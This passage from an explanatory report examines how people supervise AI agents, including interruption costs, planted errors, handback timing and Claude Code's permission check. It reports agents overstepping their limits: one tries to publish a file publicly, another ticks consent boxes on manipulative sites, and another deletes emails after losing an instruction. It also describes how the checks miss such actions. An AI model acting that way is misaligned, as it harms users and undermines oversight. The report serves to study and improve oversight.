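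The people who gained most from forced thinking liked it less than immediate advice. They rated their wish to use the system often at 3.44 out of 5 with forced thinking and 3.75 with immediate advice. The other half showed no significant dislike. Participants as a whole found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, people also tended to do best with the designs they trusted and liked least, which is a problem for a company that judges its product by user satisfaction.

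Buçinca and colleagues expected the 30-second wait to help because people would form their own answer while the picture was in front of them. Our user waits for hours, but she spends the time thinking about her report, so a slow agent alone probably won't make her think about the agent's work.

Deciding first would not have prevented the mistake in the Leeds booking either. She would have written "Monday" when asked which night she needed, because she still thought the meeting was on Tuesday. The agent's choice would then have matched hers, and she would have been surer of it than before. Deciding first exposes only disagreements between a user and her agent, so it can't catch a mistake they share.

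Forcing users to think doesn't always reduce the errors it is meant to prevent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that came from AI recommendations. The designs did worst among people low in need for cognition, who tend not to enjoy effortful thinking. The review also cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task. That suggests putting the client's latest email beside the booking, so that checking the date takes less work than planning the trip.

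### Questions about an AI's plan

An agent gives the user more to think about than a single suggestion does. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested asking users questions about the plans an AI follows. Their 214 participants judged AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake, such as a missing step, that carried through into the draft.

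One group answered a short quiz about the assumptions behind the plan's steps. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then gave feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether they had recognised the mistake.

Participants accepted faulty work least often after the quiz about assumptions and most often after the what-if exercise. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the quiz works best, but the experiment gives little reason to think that either exercise helps. The only significant difference was between those two exercises, and neither group differed significantly from people who had answered no questions. When the researchers adjusted for participants' traits and for the tasks, the result for the quiz reversed, and the quiz group had less than half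 the odds of an accurate judgment that the group without questions had.

The accompanying interviews with 12 other people are more encouraging. The questions led some participants to read parts of the plan they had skipped and to go back to the source material. One realised that the plan relied on information the source didn't contain. If a question sent our user back to her mail, she would have a good chance of seeing the second email. But one participant said the what-if exercise "interrupted my thought process", and unlike our user, these people had no report of their own to write.

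Users can also be active without evaluating the AI's work. Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without much thought. One said that even a long exchange could be mindless if it consisted of replies such as "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". Some knew they weren't checking and had decided the task didn't deserve it, while others noticed only afterwards. One became careful again after the AI cited an article that didn't exist, which they said "snapped me out of it".

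### Which remedies anyone has tested

Mitchell and colleagues collect many such measures in an inventory of ways to support people who oversee agents. Most come from earlier research, and they mark the few that are new. The table applies several of the measures to the trip to Leeds.

| Measure | What it would mean for the trip | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to a view first | She enters the night and price she expects before seeing the booking | Tested with advice about meals: fewer wrong suggestions accepted |
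| Choose when to see the AI's answer | She can look for a hotel herself before opening the agent's choice | Tested in the same experiment, with similar results |
| Answer a probing question | "What assumption does this approval rest on?" | Tested in a similar form on writing plans: no clear gain |
| Gate the action | The agent can't pay until she has verified the date | Tested as plain approval requests, with poor results; stricter gates are a proposal |
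| Plant known errors | Her review sometimes contains a deliberate mistake | Tested as a way to measure oversight; a proposal as a way to improve it |
| Enforce breaks | The software stops her after a long spell of checking | Proposed for agents, from research on fatigue |
| Track requests for evidence | The software notes whether she asks for more information when the stakes rise | A new proposal |

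Several of these measures suit an employer better than a private user. Breaks help someone who has been supervising all day, but the user with the report has hardly supervised. The inventory also recommends that the person who oversees an agent not be the one who benefits from approving its work, but with a personal agent they are always the same person.

Tracking can show when someone has stopped paying attention, for instance if review times fall while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to judge performance. People who know they are being timed can also leave a window open longer without reading it, much as the Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel.

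### Mistakes planted on purpose

Airport screeners have a task much like the user's, because nearly every bag they check is harmless but a miss can be serious. Screening software therefore sometimes adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, a technique called threat image projection. The screener learns right away that the weapon they spotted was artificial, or that they missed one.

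The reason is that people overlook rare things. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had participants search cluttered pictures for tools. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. In later laboratory work, Wolfe's group found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare ones afterwards. The effect on finding real weapons at a checkpoint is much harder to establish, because real weapons are rare and nobody can count the ones that get through.

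Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a user who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They would test an agent's trustworthiness in the same way, for example by asking it to summarise a file that someone has deliberately deleted and checking that it reports that it can't.

During the user's evening review, the software could show her a copy of a booking with the arrival moved by one day. If she approved it, the software would immediately point out the error and show the real booking, which was never altered. This would give her practice in checking dates. The feedback could also help, as it may have in the silent-fault experiment.

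Planted errors could also tell her something that her own experience can't, which is how many real errors she misses. Suppose the software plants ten errors over a few months and she catches four. During the same months she finds two real ones. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, those two are about 40% of the total:

real errors ≈ real errors found / share of planted errors caught = 2 / 0.4 = 5

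Three errors have probably got past her. This estimate is rough, because catching four out of ten planted errors is compatible with a true catch rate of about 12% to 74%, which would mean there were between three and 16 real errors. The estimate is also likely to be too low, because software can plant only the kinds of error its designers thought of, and those may be easier to spot.

Each planted error also takes up the user's time and may make her doubt good work. She might dismiss a real mistake as another test. The software would need her consent, and it would have to reveal each planted error before she acted on it, for example by telling the client the wrong day. None of the agent experiments so far has tried planted errors as a lasting feature of someone's own work. Researchers have used them to measure people, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands.

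### What regular checks take from the main task

Any demand for attention takes time from the user's own work. If each of n agents needs a check of s seconds every T seconds, the checks take up a fraction ns/T of her time. A 30-second check every ten minutes takes 5% of her time (30/600) for one agent and 25% for five, which is two hours of an eight-hour day.

She also needs time to pick up her own work again after each interruption. The table assumes that this takes another 30 seconds.

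| | One agent | Five agents, checked separately | Five agents, checked in one visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks alone | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| Checks and returning to work | 10% | 50% | 30% |

Checking all five agents in one visit saves a fifth of her working time, so software that requires checks should at least group them. Even then, checking takes 30% of it, which is a lot for someone who delegated to save time. One agent may well save her more than the 10% of an afternoon it takes to check, but running five this way would make sense only if they did a lot of work between checks.

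A fixed schedule also suits only one error rate. Under the simple model of how often to look, checking every ten minutes is close to right for an agent that makes one error an hour, but an agent that makes a tenth as many errors needs a 30-second check only about every 25 minutes.

Requiring a check only before consequential actions takes less of the user's time than requiring one at regular intervals. A 30-second check every ten minutes adds up to 12 minutes over a four-hour afternoon. If the agent takes four irreversible actions in that time, checking before each one takes two minutes, and each check comes while the user can still prevent the damage.

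### Meeting the demand without attending

The strongest reason to doubt that forced engagement works is that people learn to do only what the system checks for. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that drivers who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do that. If our user had to tick a box marked "I have checked the dates", they would probably learn to tick it without checking.

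The Tesla study also offers some hope that reminders can work. Drivers answered most of them within seconds, and Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, called them very effective at changing what drivers do. But the car accepted a movement that anyone can make while reading a phone. Forced thinking did better in the meal experiment because people had to work on the actual problem, at least when they decided before seeing the advice.

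The check should require the user to find the fact that matters. Before the agent pays for the room, its software could ask her to select the client's most recent message about the meeting. She couldn't confidently answer from memory, and while looking for the message she would come across the one that moved the meeting to Wednesday. Ticking a box or confirming "Monday" would not have led her to it.

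This works only where designers can predict which fact matters. They can for a hotel, because most mistakes concern the date, the place, the price or the cancellation terms. Such a question would be much harder to write for a reply to a client, where the mistake might be a promise the company can't keep. If the software always asked for the same message, she might also learn to click the top item in her inbox.

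Nobody knows how quickly that would happen. The drivers' habits changed over four weeks, but the meal experiment took people only about 15 minutes and the plan-writing experiment about an hour. A convincing test would follow people working with their own agents and deadlines for at least a month, and count the errors they caught in the first and last weeks.

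## Handing control back to the user

In a handback, an agent returns part of a task, a decision, or the whole task to the user. For example, an agent booking a hotel may need the user to find a client's latest email before it can complete the booking. It can hand back more by asking her to choose between three rooms, or by giving up the search and asking her to book one herself. In adaptive handback, when the agent hands work back, or how much, depends on the agent's state, the stakes, or how busy the user is.

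Regular checks take the same time whether or not anything is wrong, so alerting the user only when she is needed would save her a lot of time. But she has to get back into the task quickly enough to help, and the system has to detect when she is needed.

### Coming back to a task

Suppose the agent asks her at four o'clock to choose a hotel, while she is halfway through a paragraph about costs. She has to remember what she wanted from the trip, find out what the agent has done so far and choose one. Then she has to find her place in the paragraph. One handback makes her resume two tasks, the trip she left at two o'clock and the report she left a minute ago.

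Psychologists measure how much an interruption disrupts a task by the resumption lag, the time a person needs to pick the task up again. In *Task Interruption*, Altmann and Trafton (2004) had 96 students play a planning game with simulated tanks. Ten times in every 20 minutes, the screen switched to a radar task for 30 to 45 seconds. When the game returned, the students took 3.8 seconds on average to make their first click, twice the usual 1.9 seconds between clicks.

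Two extra seconds hardly matter in an office, but the delay there may be longer because people have to return to their work on their own, whereas the software put these students straight back into the game. Wolter and colleagues cite research in which people often took many minutes to return to what they had been doing before an alert.

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, explain why resuming is hard. Many earlier theories assumed that the mind keeps unfinished goals in a stack, so that the previous one is ready and waiting when the current one is done. Altmann and Trafton argued that a goal is an ordinary memory and fades like any other. Whichever goal is most active at a given moment directs what the person does, and a goal's activation depends on how often and how recently the person has used it:

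activation = ln(n / √T)

Here n is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind, and T is the time since they formed it. Each time T quadruples without the person recalling the goal again, its activation drops by ln 2, or about 0.7. The goals of the interruption are more recent, so they tend to be more active. An older goal can become more active than they are only with help from a cue, something the person connected with the goal before leaving it and encounters again on coming back.

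The theory therefore treats the seconds between an alert and the interruption, such as the time a phone rings before anyone answers, as especially important. In *Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003), eight people got an eight-second warning before each interruption and nine got none. Those with a warning used it to prepare, mostly by telling themselves what to do next. In the first session, they resumed about four seconds faster than the others, but the warning took about twice as long as the time it saved. The advantage had faded by the second session because the others had got faster with practice.

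The evidence for cues is mixed. In the 2004 experiments, leaving the game visible during the warning reliably helped only when the warning lasted eight seconds, and even then mainly because people who saw a blank screen instead got slower. In *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, Hodgetts and Jones found that people resumed a simple puzzle more slowly after longer and more complex interruptions. In another series of experiments, they found that changing the visual cues during the break also slowed people down.

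All of this concerns gaps of a minute or less, and the formula is a simplification for about that range, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the trip the user remembers after two hours. It does suggest some design choices. The agent's question should appear without covering her report, so that she can finish her sentence first. When she turns to the trip, the agent should show the request she typed at two o'clock, since those words are the cue she is most likely to have connected with it. But they contain the wrong day, so they would remind her of her plan without correcting it.

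### How long drivers take

Driving researchers have studied handback under much greater time pressure. Some automated cars let the driver read or watch a film, then sound an alert when they need the driver back. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Take-over time was measured from the alert, or from the hazard if there was no alert, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

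Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average, but averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table shows the effects of some of those conditions, from studies that compared them directly.

| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reached its limit | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Doing a visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
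| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Alert with sound instead of a visual alert only | −1.41 s |

The gap between the second and third rows suggests that much of the delay with a phone comes from having to put it down. Drivers with extra time check the mirrors and sit up properly before they take the wheel, which explains the seemingly odd result in the first row. A quick takeover can be a bad sign. Several studies found that drivers under time pressure responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard.

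Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well they then drove. Nearly all the studies took place in simulators, and the averages exclude drivers who never responded, so real takeovers probably take longer than the reported 2.72 seconds.

Most of this research concerns emergencies, but in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton studied unhurried handovers, such as a planned exit from a motorway. Their 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control at a simulated 70 mph, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At that speed, a car travels half a mile in the longest of those times. They concluded that designers should plan for the whole range rather than for the average driver.

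### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and step in if necessary.

According to the NTSB's report on the crash, the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and kept changing its prediction of where she was going. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before reacting at that point, so that it wouldn't brake hard for false alarms. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking at a phone, glanced up about a second before impact, and took the wheel only in the last instant.

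The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also faulted Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing nothing effective about their complacency.

Uber's self-driving software gave its operator a fifth of a second to take back control, which takes drivers nearly three seconds on average. By then, the software had been tracking an object it couldn't identify for more than four seconds. That persistent uncertainty would have been a better trigger for the alert, because once a collision was certain, it was too late for anyone to respond.

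### When the machine can stop

An agent that is about to book a hotel, unlike a car at 40 mph, can usually wait for its user to finish a paragraph. If she takes 25 seconds to reorient herself, or 25 minutes to reach the end of a section, the room will probably still be there. The driving figures are therefore a poor guide to how fast she must respond. Other findings from driving still apply: people vary enormously, practice helps, and someone who has time will use it to look around before acting. An agent's designer can give her that time.

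While the agent is paused, fares can rise, free cancellation can expire, and a client may be waiting for a reply. A pause can also leave the job half done. If the agent has paid for the train and stops before booking the room, the user is left with a non-refundable ticket and nowhere to stay. To avoid such an abrupt handover, the agent should stop before it starts a group of actions that belong together, or after it has finished them. If it has to stop in the middle, it should list what it has already done, what the user can still undo, and until when.

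### Giving the task back to keep people attentive

In the cases so far, the agent hands back control because it needs help. Aviation researchers have also tried returning a task to the pilot when the automation was handling it well, so that the pilot would stay involved in the task.

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) is the classic test. Participants flew three 30-minute sessions in a set-up much like that of the 1993 flight simulator experiment on complacency. An automatic routine monitored the engine instruments and sometimes missed a failure.

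One group got the engine task back for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, regardless of how well they had been monitoring it. In a second group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard got it back. Everyone else left the task to the automation for all 90 minutes.

All the groups caught few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Two groups then got the task back and did it by hand for ten minutes. This improved their monitoring, and both caught significantly more failures over the remaining period of about 40 minutes, when the automation was running the task again.

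The experiment can't show why returning control helped. Handling the instruments may have refreshed people's understanding of them, much as people understand a route better when they choose it themselves than when they watch a program choose it. Or the change may have broken the monotony. The experiment also stopped after 90 minutes, so it can't show whether returning control a second or tenth time would work as well as the first.

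The equivalent for the user would be sorting twenty emails or drafting two replies herself every hour or so. She might discover that a client has moved a meeting, which no status display would have shown. But she would have to interrupt her report to do part of the work she had delegated, for a benefit she couldn't see. The less disruptive version, which returns the task only to people who monitor badly, requires a record of the failures each person missed. Simulator studies have this record because the experimenters planted the failures, and an agent's maker would have to plant some too.

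Much of the research on adaptive automation also has a goal that conflicts with this one. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping the operator within a band of "proper" workload, since people lose attention when they have too little work and are overwhelmed when they have too much. By that standard, an operator with nothing to do should get a task back, but the user with the report never should, because she always has something to do. Yet her absorption in the report is what makes her lose touch with the trip, and keeping her informed would mean interrupting her when she is busiest. A reasonable compromise is to return small pieces of work between tasks, and only where an undetected mistake would be serious.

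### When a question is worth asking

When the agent wants help or confirmation, the choice is easier to reason about. Let q be the chance that the agent's next action is wrong, r the chance that the user would catch the error if the agent asked her, and L the loss if nobody caught it. Asking then saves q × r × L on average. It is worthwhile if

q × r × L > C

where C is the cost of the interruption.

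The rule derives from Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, described LookOut, a program that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, offered help if it was moderate, and opened the calendar by itself if it was high. The thresholds depended on how much the user would mind a needless question, a wrong action or a missed chance to help.

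Suppose a booking has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would cause the user trouble and expense equivalent to two hours of her time. Suppose also that she loses five minutes if interrupted mid-sentence and one minute if interrupted at a breakpoint. The table compares an attentive user with one who catches 13.6% of errors, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment on approval requests.

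| | User catches 90% | User catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving from asking | 2.2 min | 0.3 min |
| Worth asking now, at a cost of 5 min? | No | No |
| Worth asking at a breakpoint, at a cost of 1 min? | Yes, if waiting is cheap | No |
| Smallest chance of error that justifies asking now | 4.6% | 31% |
| Smallest chance of error that justifies asking at a breakpoint | 0.9% | 6.1% |

For the attentive user, holding the booking until the breakpoint is "cheap" if it does her less harm than losing about 1.2 minutes. An hour's delay usually does no harm unless the price goes up.

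With a careless user, asking is a waste of time unless the agent has serious doubts. Asking more often may not fix poor supervision, because frequent questions help make users careless. The rule treats r as a fixed property of the user, but forty questions in an afternoon will lower it for the next one, so an agent that applies the rule to each question separately will ask too often.

Designers can also raise r by showing people the combined consequence of all the steps. In the invoice experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw this refused about 76% of unsafe requests, compared with 45% when they saw a short description. In the booking example, the same increase would raise the expected saving from 1.1 to 1.8 minutes. That gain of about 42 seconds is more than twice the 17 extra seconds people took to answer the fuller requests.

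A full calculation would also include the risk that the user rejects a correct booking, which arises whenever the agent asks. It would also allow for error in all three quantities, since they are guesses. A user can estimate L for a hotel room, but few people could say whether their agent gets bookings wrong 2% of the time or 0.2%. At 0.2%, no question in the table would be worth asking.

### Waiting for a pause

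Postponing a question to a breakpoint lowers C, because the user has less to pick up again afterwards. Jenkins and colleagues' experiment on permission warnings suggests that it also raises r, because she isn't holding half a sentence in her head.

In 2008, Shamsi Iqbal and Brian Bailey tested a system that monitored people's computer activity and held notifications until its statistical models detected a breakpoint, or a pause in the work. The models found breakpoints reasonably well but had difficulty distinguishing major ones, such as finishing a document, from minor ones. People were less frustrated and responded faster when notifications waited for a breakpoint.

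If a user writing a report sends a file or closes a document, that is a good sign she has reached a pause. A gap in her typing is a poor sign, since she may be working out the next sentence. Wolter and colleagues describe the same problem with voice assistants, which can't tell a pause for thought from the end of a turn and often start talking while the user is still thinking.

Other systems try to measure how busy the person is. Research on adaptive automation has used critical events, the operator's performance on the task, and physiological signs such as heart rate as triggers for shifting control between the operator and the machine. None of these suits a private user very well. Wearing a heart-rate monitor is too much trouble for a task like booking a train, and a drop in typing speed could mean that the user is tired, thinking or on the phone.

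The simplest way to find a breakpoint may be to let the user choose it. Trafton and colleagues note that office workers strongly tend to reach a logical stopping point before they attend to an interruption. An agent can make use of this habit by displaying its question unobtrusively at the edge of the screen. But the user may never get round to it, since people tend to stay with their current task. Jin and colleagues suggest that questions which can wait should remain quietly accessible, while urgent ones need a stronger signal. They add that grouping questions together reduces interruptions but can delay an important one.

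The agent needs a deadline for each question. When booking a hotel, for example, it could show the options silently at 4:00, add a sound at 5:00, and hold a room with free cancellation if the user hasn't answered by 5:30. The sound should help, since some drivers missed or ignored purely visual alerts.

### Triggers in current products

Agents already hand decisions back to users often. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy reported that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. An agent asks these questions when it recognises that a request is vague or that there is a choice to make.

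Other triggers are external to the agent. Sidekick pauses an agent after a run of failed actions, regardless of how the agent judges its progress. In Claude Code's auto mode, if the automatic permission check blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals, according to the Anthropic announcement that made auto mode the default.

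Three blocks in a row are a reasonable sign that something is wrong, because the agent keeps trying things that the check doesn't allow. The limit of twenty total blocks is cruder, since it doesn't depend on the length of the session. If the check wrongly blocked one harmless action in a hundred, an agent that took 2,000 actions overnight would reach the limit without doing anything wrong, then sit idle until morning.

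According to Anthropic's own figures, people answering approval requests catch far fewer dangerous commands than the check does, so the fallback gives the hardest decisions in a session to the weaker reviewer. Its one advantage is that the request arrives after a series of blocks, which can give the user a reason for suspicion that the testers in the experiment never had. This only helps if the software shows the earlier blocks along with the next command. Nobody has published how well people review requests in that situation.

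### Who has control?

A handback can also fail because the person doesn't realise it has happened. In 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall short of the runway in San Francisco, and three passengers died. The pilots believed the autothrottle was maintaining their speed, but one of them had unintentionally switched it to a mode that didn't, and the aircraft became too slow to reach the runway. The cockpit display showed the mode, but nobody acted on it.

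Settings for AI agents can be just as confusing. Anthropic reports that nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that allow certain shell commands without asking, most of them broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules so that its check covers those commands, but the rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. A cautious user who turned auto mode off to approve everything personally could therefore leave the commands those rules allow unchecked.

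When an agent runs an errand, the most likely confusion is over who does the next step. Suppose the agent asks the user to pick a hotel, and she reserves a room herself. If the agent doesn't find out, it may book a second one. Or she may pick a hotel and go back to her own work, expecting the agent to continue, while it waits for her to press "resume".

*Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* tested a scheme in which the system chose the level of automation by default, but operators could overrule it when they wanted to and had time. This improved performance in a simulated robot-arm task. A personal agent could work in a similar way, provided that at every handback the agent names the next step and who should do it, and stays responsible for that step until the user accepts it. For a paused agent, that last rule mostly prevents delays, such as an afternoon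 in which neither the agent nor the user books the train. The stakes are higher in a moving car, where the same rule saves lives.

### The agent that sees no problem

The asking rule needs a value for q, which the agent supplies in most designs. In the Leeds case, the agent has an email from the client with a date in it, a free room near the office and a valid card. It would estimate q as close to zero, so it wouldn't ask. An agent that hands back control only when it has doubts won't do so for silent faults, which are the errors the user most needs to hear about.

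Better questions can't make up for an agent's failure to doubt most of its errors. For example, if the agent has doubts about 30% of its errors and the user catches 90% of those it asks about, together they catch 27% of all the errors. Even if the user caught every error the agent asked about, they would catch only 30%.

Tang and colleagues saw this problem when they tested six agents on manipulative websites without human oversight. The agents often failed to recognise the manipulation. One agent, running on GPT-4o, was told to subscribe to a content creator's page and came across a confusingly worded checkbox about personalised advertising. It assumed consent was required and ticked the box without asking the user. In other cases an agent mentioned the manipulation in its reasoning but still put finishing the task first, so an agent can fail to ask even when it has grounds for doubt.

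Those agents were from 2025, and current models would surely fall for fewer of these tricks. A more capable agent should also notice more of its own mistakes before acting and correct them without help. A larger share of the errors that still reach the user will therefore be ones the agent didn't suspect.

A check outside the agent can catch some of its mistakes. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and, to finish the job, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The permission check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. But that check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed at outsiders, so it would be unlikely to flag a hotel booking for having the wrong date.

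The rule can also work without the agent's opinion if q comes from past results. If audits show that 2% of an agent's hotel bookings are wrong, q is 2% for the next one, however confident the agent is. By the calculation above, a question at a breakpoint is then worth asking before every hotel booking if the user reads it. The agent would ask about the room in Leeds because it is a hotel room, but the question would be useful only if it included the client's latest email.

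## Setting limits in advance and leaving live checks to software

A rule that makes the agent ask before every hotel booking works even when the agent has no doubts, because the user set it before the agent started. Setting limits in advance could also replace live supervision altogether. The user would decide at two o'clock what the agent may do, software would enforce those limits while she wrote, and she would review selected results at half past five.

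One reason for this approach is that people supervise badly while doing other work. Someone absorbed in a report checks the agent too rarely and approves its requests too readily. At two o'clock, though, she is already thinking about the trip, so that is a better time to set limits. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also gives a practical reason, which is that nobody can start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps asking for approval.

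### Limits that hold while nobody is watching

Scoped permissions limit what the agent can do. For example, the user could let it read, label and draft mail but not delete any. The mail service would then refuse any deletion the agent attempted. With those permissions, Summer Yue's agent could not have deleted any mail, even if it lost the instruction to wait.

A spending cap limits the loss from a mistake but doesn't prevent the mistake. An agent given a card with £250 on it can waste at most £250, but a room for the wrong night probably costs less than that, so the payment would go through. The cap also has to apply to total spending for the afternoon, because an agent limited to £250 per purchase could make several purchases.

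If the agent drafts replies to clients, the user can keep the irreversible step of sending them for herself. She can read all the drafts together after finishing her report, though the clients have to wait until then. This only works if she reads them, since sending a draft unread is no better than approving a request without reading it.

Delayed sending holds each message the agent sends for a while so that she can cancel it. If she looks every T minutes and the software holds messages for D minutes, where D is shorter than T, the chance that she looks in time is D/T. Some mail programs let people cancel a message for up to 30 seconds, so someone who looks every 20 minutes would have a 2.5% chance of seeing a bad reply in time. Holding everything until six would work much better for her.

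Undo is useful only if someone notices the mistake and its effects can still be reversed. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested YoloFS, which shows a coding agent what each command changed and lets the agent reverse it. In 102 tasks, a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. The agent never reversed anything in 36 of them, and 33 of those ended in harm. In a second set of tasks, some of which involved leaking passwords, 21.2% ended in harm with YoloFS and 19.7% with no safeguard. Wu and colleagues note that a password can't be recalled once sent.

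### Sorting the afternoon's actions

The right limit for an action depends on how serious a mistake would be and whether the user could reverse it. Here is one way to sort the actions an agent might take with her inbox and the trip to Leeds.

| Action | Stakes | Reversible? | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive a newsletter | Low | Yes | Allow, and review a sample |
| Delete an email | Low to high | Until the bin is emptied | Allow moves to the bin, forbid permanent deletion |
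| Draft a reply | Low | Yes | Allow |
| Send a reply to a client | High | No | Keep as a draft, or hold until she has read it |
| Book a room with free cancellation | Medium | Until six o'clock | Allow within the cap, and remind her at half past five |
| Buy a non-refundable train ticket | Medium | No | Ask first, and show the client's latest email |
| Change a password or payment details | High | Perhaps not | Forbid |

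With these limits, only the train ticket interrupts her. She could avoid that by allowing only refundable tickets, which might cost more. Requiring free cancellation is one of the most useful limits for this trip, because it allows for mistakes she hasn't foreseen. If the agent booked the wrong night, she would have until six to notice and cancel.

Undoing an action doesn't always undo its consequences. Archiving is easy to reverse, but if the agent archives an unread email in which a client reschedules a meeting, the user may miss the meeting. The user might therefore exempt client emails from archiving.

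### How Claude Code's check decides

Fixed rules can't cover every action, so Claude Code's auto mode adds an automatic permission check. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the software first applies the user's rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require the agent to ask first. It then lets the agent read files and make most edits inside the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to a second model, which blocks actions that go beyond the request, involve systems the user hasn't marked as trusted, or seem to follow hostile instructions the agent has read.

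When Anthropic introduced the check, the second model worked in two stages. It first made a quick yes-or-no decision that favoured blocking. If it flagged an action, it evaluated the action again with step-by-step reasoning. This second stage reduced the share of harmless actions it blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%.

The second model sees the user's messages and most of the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent reads. So the agent can't persuade the second model to approve an action, and instructions on a hostile web page can't reach it directly. But a check built this way also couldn't see the client's emails.

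The model also has to decide what the user has consented to. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, some blocks are absolute, and the user can lift others by naming the exact action. For example, the user can authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, by asking the agent to force-push a particular branch, but not by asking it to "clean up the repo".

In Anthropic's tests at launch, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check's model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user.

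The check does much worse when requests are vague. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, and 81.0% of the unsafe actions got through. Over a third of the changes the agent made were file edits, which the check doesn't review. Among the actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure to the kind of request they tested. They tested an early version, but most people's requests to a personal agent, such as "Archive the mail that needs no answer", are probably closer to theirs than to a precise command.

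Wu and colleagues tried to improve on such checks by looking at what a command does. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed environment without network access, records what changed, and keeps the result only if a model approves it. Of the 102 tasks with a harmful hidden tool, 62.7% ended in harm with Claude Code's check, which ran on a substitute model, compared with 6.9% when Caper replaced it. The method suits changes to files, which software can copy and restore, but an action such as paying a hotel is harder to test this way.

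### The check's record in real use

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers used staged commands, but Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the account holders had agreed to the use of their data. A model rated each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. On the ten-point severity scale, a 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on.

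Harm of at least that severity, which the user had not explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the check. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Users chose for themselves whether to use the check, because it did not become the default until August. The two groups may therefore have differed in ways that random assignment would have largely evened out. At launch, Anthropic had advised users not to use the check in place of careful review on high-stakes systems. Anyone who followed this advice kept their riskiest work under manual approval, so serious harm would be more common there even if the check made no difference.

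Looking only at flagged sessions can also make two equally safe methods appear to differ. Suppose each method was used in the same number of sessions, and 24 sessions with each did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 sessions with the check and 381 with manual approval, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 2.4% and 6.3%. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each group.

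The comparison makes it less likely that the check did well only because the experiment was staged, but it doesn't show that switching to the check would cut a particular user's risk by more than half. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live service, and its documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

### Why an instruction is a weak boundary

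A user can also set limits by telling the agent what not to do. According to Anthropic, these instructions influence what the model tries to do, while Claude Code's software enforces permission rules whatever the model tries. The check also considers limits stated in conversation, such as a request to wait for review. But compaction can remove the message that contained the limit, which is how Yue explained the deleted emails. Anthropic recommends a permission rule for any limit that has to hold.

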